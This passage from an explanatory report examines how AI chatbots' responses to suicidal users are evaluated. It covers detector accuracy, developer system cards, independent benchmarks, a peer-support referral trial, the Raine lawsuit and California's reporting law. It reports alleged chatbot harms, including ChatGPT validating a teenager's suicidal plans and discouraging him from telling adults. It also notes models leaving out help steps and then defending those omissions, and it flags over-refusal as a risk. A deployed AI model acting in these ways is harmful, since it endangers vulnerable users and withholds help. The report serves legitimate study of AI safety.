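The detector in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and only about one flag in eight was right. Raising its sensitivity to 95% would barely help. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% means about 1,500 users at risk in every million. The detector would now flag 1,425 of them, but the 9,985 false alarms would remain, so the share of flags that are right would be:

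1,425 / (1,425 + 9,985) = 12.5%, or one in eight

Specificity matters far more, because almost no users should be flagged. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% would make 59% of flags correct. For psychosis and mania, which OpenAI estimates at 0.07% of users, only about one in 16 flags would be correct with a detector that has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

OpenAI discusses the same trade-off in terms of recall (another word for sensitivity) and precision (the share of flags that are correct). It accepts some false alarms to catch enough real cases. The October announcement gave neither figure for its detector, which makes the other live estimates harder to interpret.

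The 0.15% figure is one of those estimates. The detector in the example would flag 1.14% of users, more than seven times the true share. If OpenAI's estimate is roughly right, the company must have used a far more specific method or corrected for false alarms.

Detection errors also affect the 65% fall in failing replies. If most flagged conversations are false alarms, most of the replies behind that figure went to people who were not in danger. Missed cases may be a bigger problem, because a detector is likely to overlook subtle conversations, in which ChatGPT may also have missed the distress and replied badly. If the same taxonomy shaped both the detector and the model, they are especially likely to miss the same people, and the live figures would then leave out many of the worst failures.

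### Simulated users and longer conversations

Most of OpenAI's work in 2026 has dealt with signs that appear gradually. In May the company reported changes that help ChatGPT use what a user said earlier, including in previous conversations, which it carries over as safety summaries. Within a single long conversation, the rate of safe replies improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases. Across separate conversations, it improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so readers can't tell how large the gains were or how well ChatGPT did before the changes. The test conversations simulated high-risk situations.

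OpenAI also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A summary that wrongly records a past suicide threat could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary question as dangerous, and one that omits a real threat could make it miss the danger. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. This result comes from users, but it measures which replies they liked in everyday chats.

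Earlier tests had a fixed script and graded only the last reply. The newer ones use simulated users, whose messages depend on what the model has just written, and grade every reply. They resemble the conversations between school staff and trained actors in the study by Cross and colleagues, except that these simulated users are designed to push the model into mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, gives results for both kinds of test:

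| Model | Self-harm, simulated users | Self-harm, fixed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.6% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 83.9% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 85.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.7% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 90.1% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 91.1% | 93.2% |

In tests with simulated users, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policies rose from 3.3% with the June model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The fixed test showed almost no change, so it would not have detected this increase. A separate self-harm test for users under 18 also showed no significant change.

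These percentages refer to single replies, and a person in distress may receive dozens. If failures occurred independently, a user who got ten replies from a model with a 90.1% score would have only a 35% chance of seeing no failures, compared with 71% at the June model's score. In practice, failures probably cluster in the same few conversations, so a larger share of users would see none. But if conversations are about equally long, the share with at least one failure must be at least as high as the share of replies that fail.

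OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol anyway. In online experiments it had seen no increase in undesirable replies on self-harm, and it said it would look into why the two results differed. They may differ because real users rarely push as hard as the simulated ones, or because the company's other safeguards stopped some failures. Undesirable replies may also have increased but stayed too rare for the experiments to detect the change, which is hard to judge because the card does not give the experiments' size. The experiments measured the replies real people received, but not what those people did next.

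OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a further set of hard conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intention, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. OpenAI ran this test with and without safety information from earlier chats, and reports significant gains on every set. Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests with simulated users on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. The company also checked how often the model refused harmless requests, because a chatbot that treated every sad remark as an emergency could do well on the other tests but be useless to most people. All of these tests score the model's behaviour without following up on what happens to users.

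Later that month, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented an open benchmark, a standard test that other developers can also run. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it. OpenAI acknowledges that most evaluations had concentrated on emergencies and used broad criteria set in advance, which left out everyday stress, difficult relationships and people worried about someone else. Gatekeepers have many such conversations, some of them before a crisis. The benchmark also evaluates the AI's responses. By October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both included it alongside the tests with simulated users.

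### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also publishes tests on suicide and self-harm. One measures how often its models respond appropriately over several turns of conversation, and Anthropic reports the results with 95% confidence intervals. A second test uses real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users shared anonymously through a feedback button. The researchers give Claude the first part of a conversation and ask it to continue.

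This test is hard because the earlier replies in the conversations come from older Claude models that sometimes responded badly. The new model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. The test therefore measures whether Claude can recover from a bad start, and a low score would not mean that Claude usually starts badly. The conversations come from real users, but those users never see the new reply, so nobody can learn whether it would have helped them.

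In June 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reported "some regressions" in responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely dealt with these problems, and with some on child safety, by changing its Claude app's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. This fix is quick but changes only the product that uses the prompt, so another company building a companion app on the same model would have to write its own instructions. In an independent evaluation published in August 2026, the research organisation Transluce studied this difference between chatbot apps and the versions that outside evaluators usually test.

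Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes similar aims for Gemini, its chatbot. Google trains Gemini to recognise when someone may be in an acute mental health situation and direct them to real-world help. The company designs replies to encourage people to seek help without validating urges to self-harm, and trains Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs. These aims do not show how often Gemini succeeds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for its approach to evaluation. Neither the aims nor that reference is a measurement in users.

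### The case for testing replies

Developers have good reasons to test replies rather than wait for evidence about users. A company can run thousands of test conversations before each release, repeat them on the next model and see which replies got worse. Finding the same failures in live traffic is slower because the relevant messages are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a random sample would need about two million messages to include 1,000 of them. A trial that measured suicide attempts would take far longer, and the model would probably be out of date by the end.

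Testing with simulated users also has an ethical advantage, because it can expose a dangerous reply without putting anyone at risk. A developer does not need to count injuries before correcting a plainly dangerous reply, such as one that helps a suicidal person plan an attempt. Gatekeeper trainers have no equally convenient method, since they cannot rerun a teacher's conversation with a pupil or correct every trainee at once.

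This argument is strongest for preventing harmful replies. It gives less reason to believe that a compliant reply helps, because a test conversation ends without anyone deciding whether to call a crisis line. A test also prevents harm only if the company has it in time and acts on the result. OpenAI released the August 2025 version of GPT-5 before it had its tests on psychosis and mania. When OpenAI later ran them, the model failed 73% of the conversations, and by then the model had been answering users for about seven weeks.

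## Independent tests of whether models act on what they recognise

Researchers have given chatbots a test used on human helpers, the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2). It contains 24 remarks by imaginary patients with suicidal thoughts, each followed by two possible replies from a helper. The test-taker rates every reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the total difference between these ratings and those of a panel of suicide experts, so a lower score is better.

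In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) tested three chatbots in July 2024. The table shows the chatbots' scores alongside some that earlier studies recorded for people.

| Who rated the replies | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 |
| US master's-level counsellors, after training | 41.0 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45.7 |
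| Experienced volunteers at a Belgian crisis line | 47.5 |
| US school staff, after ASIST | 49.9 |
| US school staff, before ASIST | 52.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 |
| US master's-level counsellors, before training | 54.7 |
| Italian general practitioners | 91.1 |

Claude's ratings differed from the experts' by an average of about three-quarters of a point, less than those of any group of people in the comparison. Gemini did about as well as untrained school staff. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

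Rating other people's replies is also much easier than helping. The questionnaire identifies the patient as possibly suicidal and supplies the replies, whereas a chatbot in a real conversation has to detect the distress and write the reply itself. McBain and colleagues write, "Serving as referee is not the same as active engagement." The questionnaire dates from 1997, so it may also have been in the models' training data.

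All three chatbots rated replies more favourably than the experts did, by 0.6 to 0.9 points on average. This leniency matters for newer tests, in which one language model writes the replies and other models usually mark them.

### How DistressBench scores a reply

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested the replies that models write. The researchers work or worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and almost always three in the other 419. The researchers ran each of 25 models from ten developers through every conversation three times.

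Each conversation has its own list of about ten criteria, such as giving the number of the 988 crisis line. A language model drafted most of the lists from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria, added 1,731 more, and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20 according to its importance in that conversation. The score for one reply is:

S = (w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

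Here w is a criterion's weight, and ℓ is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Suppose a list has three criteria: recognising suicidal thoughts (weight 15), naming a crisis line (18) and suggesting a way to calm down (7). A reply that does everything except name a crisis line scores (15 + 7) / 40, or 55%. A model's overall score is its average over all conversations and runs.

A panel of three language models (Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judges by majority vote whether a reply meets each criterion. To check the panel, three clinicians judged replies to 75 of the conversations. Rein and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.64 between pairs of clinicians and 0.73 between the panel and individual clinicians. A majority vote of three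 is steadier than any one person's judgment, so the panel's higher score doesn't necessarily mean it is more expert.

The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. The best model met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations, and the median model did so in 2.3%. The next table breaks the scores down by area.

| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model in that area |
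|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Pointing to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation (steps that reduce distress) | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Stating that the AI is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models did best where they only had to avoid doing something wrong. The median model would have scored 94.5% on a test for harmful content alone, even though it met fewer than half of the de-escalation criteria. The very low figure for disclaimers is less worrying, because the drafting model put a disclaimer criterion in every list whether or not the conversation called for a disclaimer, and leaving these criteria out does not change the ranking.

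Meta, which bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, made the three highest-scoring models and also one of the judges. To test for bias, the researchers rescored the replies with three different judges, none made by Meta. The new judges were stricter, but the top five models kept the same order. This largely rules out a biased judge as the reason for Meta's lead, but the scoring criteria could still happen to suit the way its models write.

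### The recognition-action gap

The recognition-action gap is calculated only from conversations in which a model meets every criterion for recognising the crisis. It is the share of those conversations in which the model then misses at least one help-giving step that the clinicians specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. Across all models and runs:

12,824 / 36,337 = 35.3%

The best model missed a step in 15.9% of the conversations it had fully recognised, and the weakest in 69.6%. These percentages come from different sets of conversations, because the best model fully recognised 1,786 and the weakest only 322. A model that recognised only the most obvious crises could therefore have a low percentage of missed steps and still be a poor helper.

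The measure applies to 713 of the 718 conversations. Across all 53,475 attempts at these conversations (25 models, three runs each), models fully recognised the crisis in 68%, and in 44% they both recognised it and took every specified step.

Some of the remaining 32% may not be real failures of recognition. Clinicians agreed less on recognition than on any other area, giving the same verdict on 75.1% of these criteria. The instructions did not specify whether a reply must name the distress or can show recognition by acting on it. A reply that gave a crisis line without naming the distress might therefore fail on recognition, and the conversation would then not count towards the gap between recognition and action.

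The 35.3% is also easy to misread as the share of people to whom a model offered no help. Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 conversations from the gap and found:

- 94.5% included some encouragement to contact a crisis line, emergency services, a professional or a trusted person.
- 77.0% named a crisis line or emergency service at some point.
- 8.0% offered nothing adequate to the risk the user had expressed.
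- 5.5% offered no route to human help at all.

If the sample is representative, models offered no route to help in about 2% of the conversations they had fully recognised (0.353 × 0.055) and no adequate route in about 3%. Most of the gap consists of incomplete or generic advice. Some of it arises because the judges give credit only for the final reply. In 25 of the 120 longer conversations in the sample, the model had offered a route to help earlier and did not repeat it, although a user can still call a phone number received two messages before.

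The researchers also tested whether models could tell what they had left out. They showed a model its own reply beside a clinician's reply that met the missing criterion, and asked which was better. Separately, they told it the criterion and asked which reply met it. Of the weight lost to missed criteria, 85% came from cases where the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but did not prefer it, and only 4% came from cases where it could not tell the replies apart.

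A quiz on crisis support would miss most of these omissions, because the models can apply the criteria once someone states them. In 39.4% of their explanations about missing help-giving steps, the models argued that leaving the step out was right, and the study cannot show whether they or the clinicians had the better judgement. Style also played a part, as models preferred the alternative reply in only 10.4% of comparisons when a clinician had written it, but in 34.0% when another model had.

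An automatic filter can also prevent a model from replying. Claude Fable 5 returned a blank reply in 7.5% of its attempts. These blanks came back much faster than its real answers, and 46 of the 66 conversations with a blank final reply had one on all three runs. Both patterns suggest that a filter was blocking the replies. Blanks affected 34.2% of attempts at conversations with escalating distress but only 0.8% of attempts at those about planning suicide. The researchers could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, and people who use the Claude app may never encounter it.

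The blank replies also distort the comparison between Claude Fable 5 and the next version, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored higher overall, 71.6% against 69.4%, only because it replied more often. In conversations that both versions answered, it scored lower, 72.6% against 74.9%.

### Long replies and clinicians' overall judgement

Longer replies have more room to meet criteria, and within a conversation they scored higher (a correlation of 0.43). Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Muse Spark fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment probably goes too far, because naming a crisis line or setting out a safety plan takes words. The recognition-action gap hardly changed with length, from 36.5% for the shortest quarter of replies to 33.7% for the longest.

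A person in crisis may not read 747 words, and the scoring does not account for this. The clinicians' overall opinions could have shown whether it matters. They also said whether they would send each of 492 final replies to the user. The replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, and those they would not send met 58.2%. In a random pair with one reply of each kind, the one the clinician would send would score higher about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

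Even that weak link is uncertain, because the clinicians agreed little more than chance would predict on which replies they would send. They agreed fairly well on whether a reply named a crisis line, but not on whether it was a good reply. The researchers therefore advise reading the score as a measure of criteria met, not of care delivered. Small differences between models on DistressBench are a poor guide to which one a distressed person should use.

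### Exploring risk in K-Bench

In DistressBench, the user's messages are the same whatever the model writes. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) used 200 simulated patients, played by a language model, who responded to what the tested model wrote and revealed their situation gradually over up to 20 turns. Forty were at no particular risk. The other 160 were at risk of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, and most had more than one of these risks.

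The researchers tested 125 configurations, each a combination of a model, its standing instructions and a reasoning setting. Scores for clinical judgement, which covers recognising and interpreting risk, averaged 99.8 out of 100. Risk exploration includes asking how immediate the danger is, what has happened before, what makes things worse and what keeps the person safe. Scores for it averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1.

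A model can therefore recognise danger and reply warmly without finding out how serious the danger is. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that the open model OLMo-2-32b was less likely to invite users to say more when they showed more signs of suicide risk.

QPR trainees learn to ask about suicide and leave the assessment to a professional, so they too might score poorly on the part of K-Bench that tests how far a model explores risk. Its standard is closer to that of ASIST. That may be reasonable for a chatbot if the user has told nobody else, but a low score does not necessarily mean that a model failed to ask the most important question.

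Most of these differences don't show in the overall scores. The lowest-ranked configuration scored 81.2 overall but 52.4 on the two risk measures combined. The scoring also leaves out anything a conversation did not reach within 20 turns. A model that was still exploring one risk when the conversation ended would lose no points for never getting to safety planning or referral. K-Bench is therefore better evidence of how models ask questions than of whether they connect people to help.

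K-Bench's results are also relevant to OpenAI's decision to send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. In 30 comparisons of the same model at different settings, more reasoning improved the combined risk score in nine and worsened it in 21. The score fell by an average of 0.58 points, which could be due to chance. OpenAI's router may still help because it switches between models as well as settings, but more reasoning alone did not reliably improve replies in these comparisons.

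Several of the researchers have ties to companies in the field. Kivira Health helped fund the study, and its chief technology officer, Matthew Vowels, co-led it with his wife, Laura Vowels. Another contributor consulted for Kivira and joined OpenAI after finishing his work on the study. OpenAI had no part in it, but its model GPT-4o both played the patients and judged the conversations, and its GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score.

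The two benchmarks give very different results for the same models. Llama 4 Maverick came last on DistressBench with 41.2% and met only 20.2% of the criteria for recognising distress, but it scored 95.0 overall on K-Bench with ordinary instructions. Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined risk score on K-Bench but came 16th of 25 on DistressBench, partly because of its blank replies. Both results for Llama could be correct, since K-Bench gives a model up to 20 turns to notice a risk and DistressBench often gives it one. But neither score is enough on its own to show how well a model recognises distress.

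### VERA-MH and the referral problem

VERA-MH covers only suicide risk and scores asking and referring separately. Spring Health, a mental health company, launched it with partners in October 2025, according to its *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation*. The company has a stake in the standards for its own market, but it published the code and invited outside criticism of the test.

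One language model plays the user, and another judges the whole conversation on five points: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it by asking, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and stays within the proper limits of an AI. The middle points resemble the steps of QPR. The judge rates each point that applies as best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, or high potential for harm. The most serious fault determines the rating, so good advice elsewhere cannot make up for a dangerous omission.

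A reply that offers help in an overwhelming way counts as suboptimal, so some of the long replies that did well on DistressBench might lose marks here.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an early version of the test against clinicians. They used 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In half of them, the automated judge found that the chatbot had failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe, and rated this as high potential for harm. In 12%, the chatbot gave no specific 24-hour crisis service. The study was mainly meant to test the judge, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the chatbots perform.

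Bentley, Van Ark and colleagues applied VERA-MH to ten general-purpose models in a 2026 Harvard Business School working paper. According to Rein and colleagues, the models did best at detecting risk, and none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding users to human care. That looks far worse than the median of 70.3% for pointing to suitable help on DistressBench. The scoring probably explains much of the difference, since DistressBench gives partial credit and VERA-MH rates a conversation by its worst fault.

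Rein and colleagues consider this agreement the best evidence that the gap comes from the models and not from their own test. It is good evidence because the two teams used different conversations, criteria and judges. But both teams used invented users and had language models do the judging, so a weakness common to those methods could affect both results.

### How far to trust model judges and simulated patients

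In the check of VERA-MH, three clinicians rated each conversation. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the judge's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.81. A majority verdict is easier to match than one person's, so the higher figure does not mean the judge was more reliable than the clinicians. When Bentley and colleagues treated the judge as one more rater, agreement was 0.76, almost the same as the clinicians' 0.77.

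K-Bench has the same problem. Its judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. Vowels and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge is more consistent than the clinicians. But suppose, as in the calculation for OpenAI's test, that the consensus is always right and clinicians err at random. Clinicians who are right on 94.4% of items would then agree with each other on 89.4% (0.944² + 0.056²), so the judge did about as well as one typical clinician. On risk exploration, the same calculation gives about 90% for a clinician, compared with 87.0% for the judge.

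The K-Bench judge matched the consensus on clinical judgement every time. This is limited evidence of the judge's accuracy, because nearly every model passes these items, so a judge that always answered "yes" would usually be right.

Missed dangers are the more serious mistakes. VERA-MH's judge missed 15% to 23% of the ratings in which most clinicians saw high potential for harm, depending on the model used as judge. For GPT-4o, overestimates and underestimates of harm were about equally common, so they would largely cancel out in a chatbot's average score. The errors still matter to a developer who needs to find the particular conversations that went wrong.

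Clinicians can differ just as sharply. When two of them disagreed about a conversation in the VERA-MH check, the most common split was between ratings of "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Bentley and colleagues see this as a reason to clarify the definitions. Until the definitions are clearer, any score will depend partly on whose view of good practice the judge has learned.

Simulated users are harder to check than judges. Clinicians gave VERA-MH's simulated users an average of 3.4 out of 5 for how realistically they presented their problems and 2.9 for how they communicated. The researchers had instructed the simulated users how openly to talk about suicide, but clinicians' ratings of their openness matched those instructions only 36.5% of the time. People who reveal little are the hardest to recognise, and the test may not represent them as intended.

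Vowels and colleagues compared the wording of K-Bench's simulated patients with that of real people in 50 conversations with a chatbot called Amanda, and found substantial overlap. But those conversations came from studies that excluded people at risk. The comparison therefore supports the realism of the no-risk patients, but does not show whether the suicidal ones talk like real suicidal people.

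An updated version of VERA-MH has 100 simulated users instead of ten. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) also had to correct unnatural habits in early simulated users, which wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely.

One alternative is to study what real users write. Stamatis and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody knows how closely the language in small simulated test sets resembles real use, and they audited more than 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Some of the researchers are affiliated with the company. The chatbot's users chose a product built for emotional support, so they may write differently from someone who mentions suicide to ChatGPT while asking for homework help.

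### Comparison with human trainees

Gatekeepers, too, often don't act on what they know, as in the Dutch study. But that evidence came from self-reports by people who may have had no chance to act. In a benchmark, every model gets the same chance and researchers can read exactly what it wrote, so the evidence of a gap between knowing and acting is considerably stronger for models than for people.

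The failures also differ in kind. More than three-quarters of the school staff in the Georgia trial asked no student about suicide, whereas a model in the recognition-action gap has usually offered some help but missed a step that a clinician wanted. We therefore cannot tell from the 35.3% figure whether models do better or worse than teachers. DistressBench has no comparable score for people either. The clinicians' own replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians wrote or edited them with the criteria in view. A fair comparison would give gatekeepers and crisis counsellors the same messages without the criteria, much as Cross and colleagues gave all their trainees the same actor's script.

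Changing a model's instructions may not improve it. When Vowels and colleagues instructed models to be warm, listen and gently clarify possible risk, one weak model's combined risk score rose by 17.9 points, but the score fell in 37 of 61 comparisons.

Gatekeepers and models both need the other person's cooperation, but the benchmarks provide little evidence about it. VERA-MH's simulated users could end a conversation when they seemed unlikely to learn anything more, and Belli and colleagues report that many did so in apparent frustration. A real user might do the same, or might call the crisis line after the second message and never write again, and the transcript could look identical in both cases.

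## What users do after the AI's reply, and how they fare

Someone has to ask the user or the crisis line to find out whether the user called after a chatbot's reply. Koko, a company with an online peer-support service, asked its users in 2017 as part of a randomised trial.

### The Koko trial

People on Koko post short descriptions of stressful situations, and other users reply. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether a few automated messages could persuade users in crisis to contact a service. Robert Morris co-founded Koko, so he had a stake in the result.

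The company randomly assigned all 39,450 people who joined over six weeks to a treatment or control group at sign-up. Software then checked their posts for signs of serious, imminent danger, and trained moderators decided the cases the software could not classify with confidence. Together they flagged 1,580 users.

Every flagged user saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The control group then used Koko as usual. The treatment group had to say how likely they were to try the services. Anyone who did not choose "very likely" could pick from a menu of reasons for holding back and read a short answer to each. Someone who feared that a crisis line would send the police, for example, learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

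Five hours later, Koko sent a follow-up survey that asked, "Did you try any of the resources I sent you?"

| | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | 805 | 775 |
| Answered the follow-up survey | 327 | 325 |
| Reported using a service, as a share of those who answered | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Reported using a service, as a share of all flagged users | 16.1% | 20.5% |

Among those who answered, people in the treatment group were 23% more likely to report using a service (95% interval 3% to 46%). That is about one extra person for every 11 in the treatment group. The last row treats everyone who did not answer as not having used a service, which gives one extra person for every 23. (The paper prints the ratio for this row as 1.20, but its percentages give 1.27.)

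The trial suggests that referral uptake can be improved with little effort, without a better detector or a more sympathetic reply. It also suggests that roughly 40% of people use a plain list of services if those who ignored the survey behaved like those who answered, but closer to 16% if hardly any nonrespondents contacted a service. The lower figure is quite possible, because people who followed the advice have more reason to answer.

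These results rely on what users reported, and "try" is vague and might include opening a web page. For more than 40% of the people in each group who answered yes, the researchers do not know which service they used. The treatment group had also just read several messages in favour of crisis services, so they had a clearer idea of which answer Koko hoped for, as gatekeeper trainees do after a course. Jaroszewski and colleagues recommend that future studies use objective measures, such as tracking on the platform.

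Some of the survey answers are hard to interpret. About a third of flagged users told Koko that they were not in crisis themselves, either because the system had made a mistake or because they had written about someone else. Yet 41% of the survey respondents who had reported a mistake said they had used a crisis service. The researchers suspect that some of them had denied a real crisis. Some respondents may also have said yes without having contacted anyone, which would make reported uptake too high in both groups.

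It is also unclear what made the difference. People who explored more of the reasons on the menu were no more likely to use a service. Asking people how likely they were to try one may itself have had an effect, since only the treatment group had to answer that question. People's intentions were a fairly poor guide to their actions. Of those who said they were very likely to use a service, 69% reported doing so, compared with 43% of the others.

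Among people who were reluctant to use a service, the most common reason was "I just want to chat" (53%), followed by fear of the police (43%) and the feeling that their thoughts were too intense (31%). A ChatGPT user who wants to chat is already doing so, and a phone number may seem like an attempt to get rid of them. When the researchers knew which service people had used, it was a text line at least three times as often as a phone hotline. But Koko's users were young (18 on average in a separate survey), and older people may prefer to call.

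The results cover only people whom Koko detected. In a test on more than 10,000 posts, its system caught 64% of those that trained coders considered a crisis, so it probably missed many users who needed help. The researchers also measured nothing after people took up a referral, so they do not know whether those who contacted a service felt better or were safer a week later.

### Crisis-line notices on other platforms

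Social media companies have shown users crisis-line numbers for years, but Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) note in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* that little research has examined whether young people use the hotlines that platforms suggest automatically. They ran a randomised test of a short online programme on social media designed to increase that use.

*Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* describes how one such system works. Tumblr, a blogging platform, monitored searches for more than 1,300 terms related to mental health, including slang and deliberate misspellings. A user who searched for one of them saw a panel with links to crisis lines and other resources. Koko's chatbot also sent the user a direct message asking them to type "hi" to begin.

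Users can drop out at each of these steps. Some close the panel, some ignore the message, and some reply but never open a link. An evaluation that begins with people who typed "hi" would leave out most of the reluctant users, whom a referral most needs to persuade. The keyword list also reaches only people who search for something on it.

Figures from the Dutch suicide prevention helpline suggest that many people drop out before contacting it. About 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website, and 70% of them score high for severity. Fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. These people had sought out the website and taken the test, so neither a failure to recognize their distress nor a lack of information can explain why so few took the next step. Some may have called without opening the page, and others may already have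 had help.

The helpline responded with a trial modelled on Koko's. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, the trial's protocol, describes plans to add a similar set of messages to the self-test and to look separately at men and middle-aged people, who are at higher risk. Two of the Koko researchers also helped develop ResourceBot, which Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) describe in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*. The tool follows fixed rules to encourage people to use crisis services when they report suicidal thoughts during a monitoring study.

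Companies that run general chatbots have much of the relevant information but have published little of it. In February 2026, OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" with its parental controls, but did not state how many families had linked accounts, how many alerts it had sent or what parents did when they received one. Even a count of alerts would measure only the company's action, not whether a parent read the message within a minute and talked to the child that evening or found it the next morning.

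### Referrals in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August. Both his parents and OpenAI have cited counts from the conversations to support their accounts.

The parents claim in their complaint that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by their son, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They allege that the chatbot gave him harmful information and validated his plans. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims* reports that they also allege it urged him not to talk to adults about what he was going through.

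OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, the company said the chatbot had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", according to Claims Journal (2025). It also said that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, and that people he had turned to for help had ignored him. The company argued that a full reading of the chat history supports its position, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). By February 2026, a court had brought this and similar cases against OpenAI together in one California proceeding.

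Both sides' counts could be accurate. A chatbot can name a crisis line in one message and give a dangerous answer in the next, and a count of referrals includes only the first message. A large number of referrals to one person also suggests that the earlier ones did not work, since he might not have needed so many if he had accepted help early on. An evaluator who saw only the total could take it as evidence of diligence or of a system repeating an ineffective response.

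The parents' figures are no easier to interpret. The 1,275 mentions of suicide could include both replies that recommended a suicide hotline and replies that encouraged a suicidal plan. Dividing the 100 referrals by the 200 flagged messages also wouldn't show how often ChatGPT referred him, because the two numbers come from opposing parties who counted different things, and several referrals might have followed a single message.

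If the parents' figure of more than 200 flags is right, OpenAI's system detected the danger repeatedly, and recognition was not the main problem. The important questions are how the company and its chatbot acted on that information and whether anything they did reached him. The court may decide who was responsible, but one death cannot show how often referrals help other users.

### What California will count

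California's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), will make public the number of referrals to crisis services. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that this definition is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as products sold as companions. Operators must have a protocol for suicidal users that includes a notice referring them to a crisis service.

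From July 2027, each operator must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report with three items:

- the number of crisis referral notices it issued in the previous calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
- its protocols for preventing the chatbot from giving replies about suicidal thoughts or actions.

The office will publish data from the reports on its website. The only number in the reports is the count of notices, which measures link 2. The law does not require operators to report how many different people received a notice, how many opened a link or contacted a service, or what happened to them. The law limits the reports to the listed items, so operators cannot add these figures, but they could publish them elsewhere.

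Counting notices per user can mislead. In its trial, Koko gave flagged users in both groups the same list of services, so the counts would have been about equal, but reported use of the services differed by nine percentage points.

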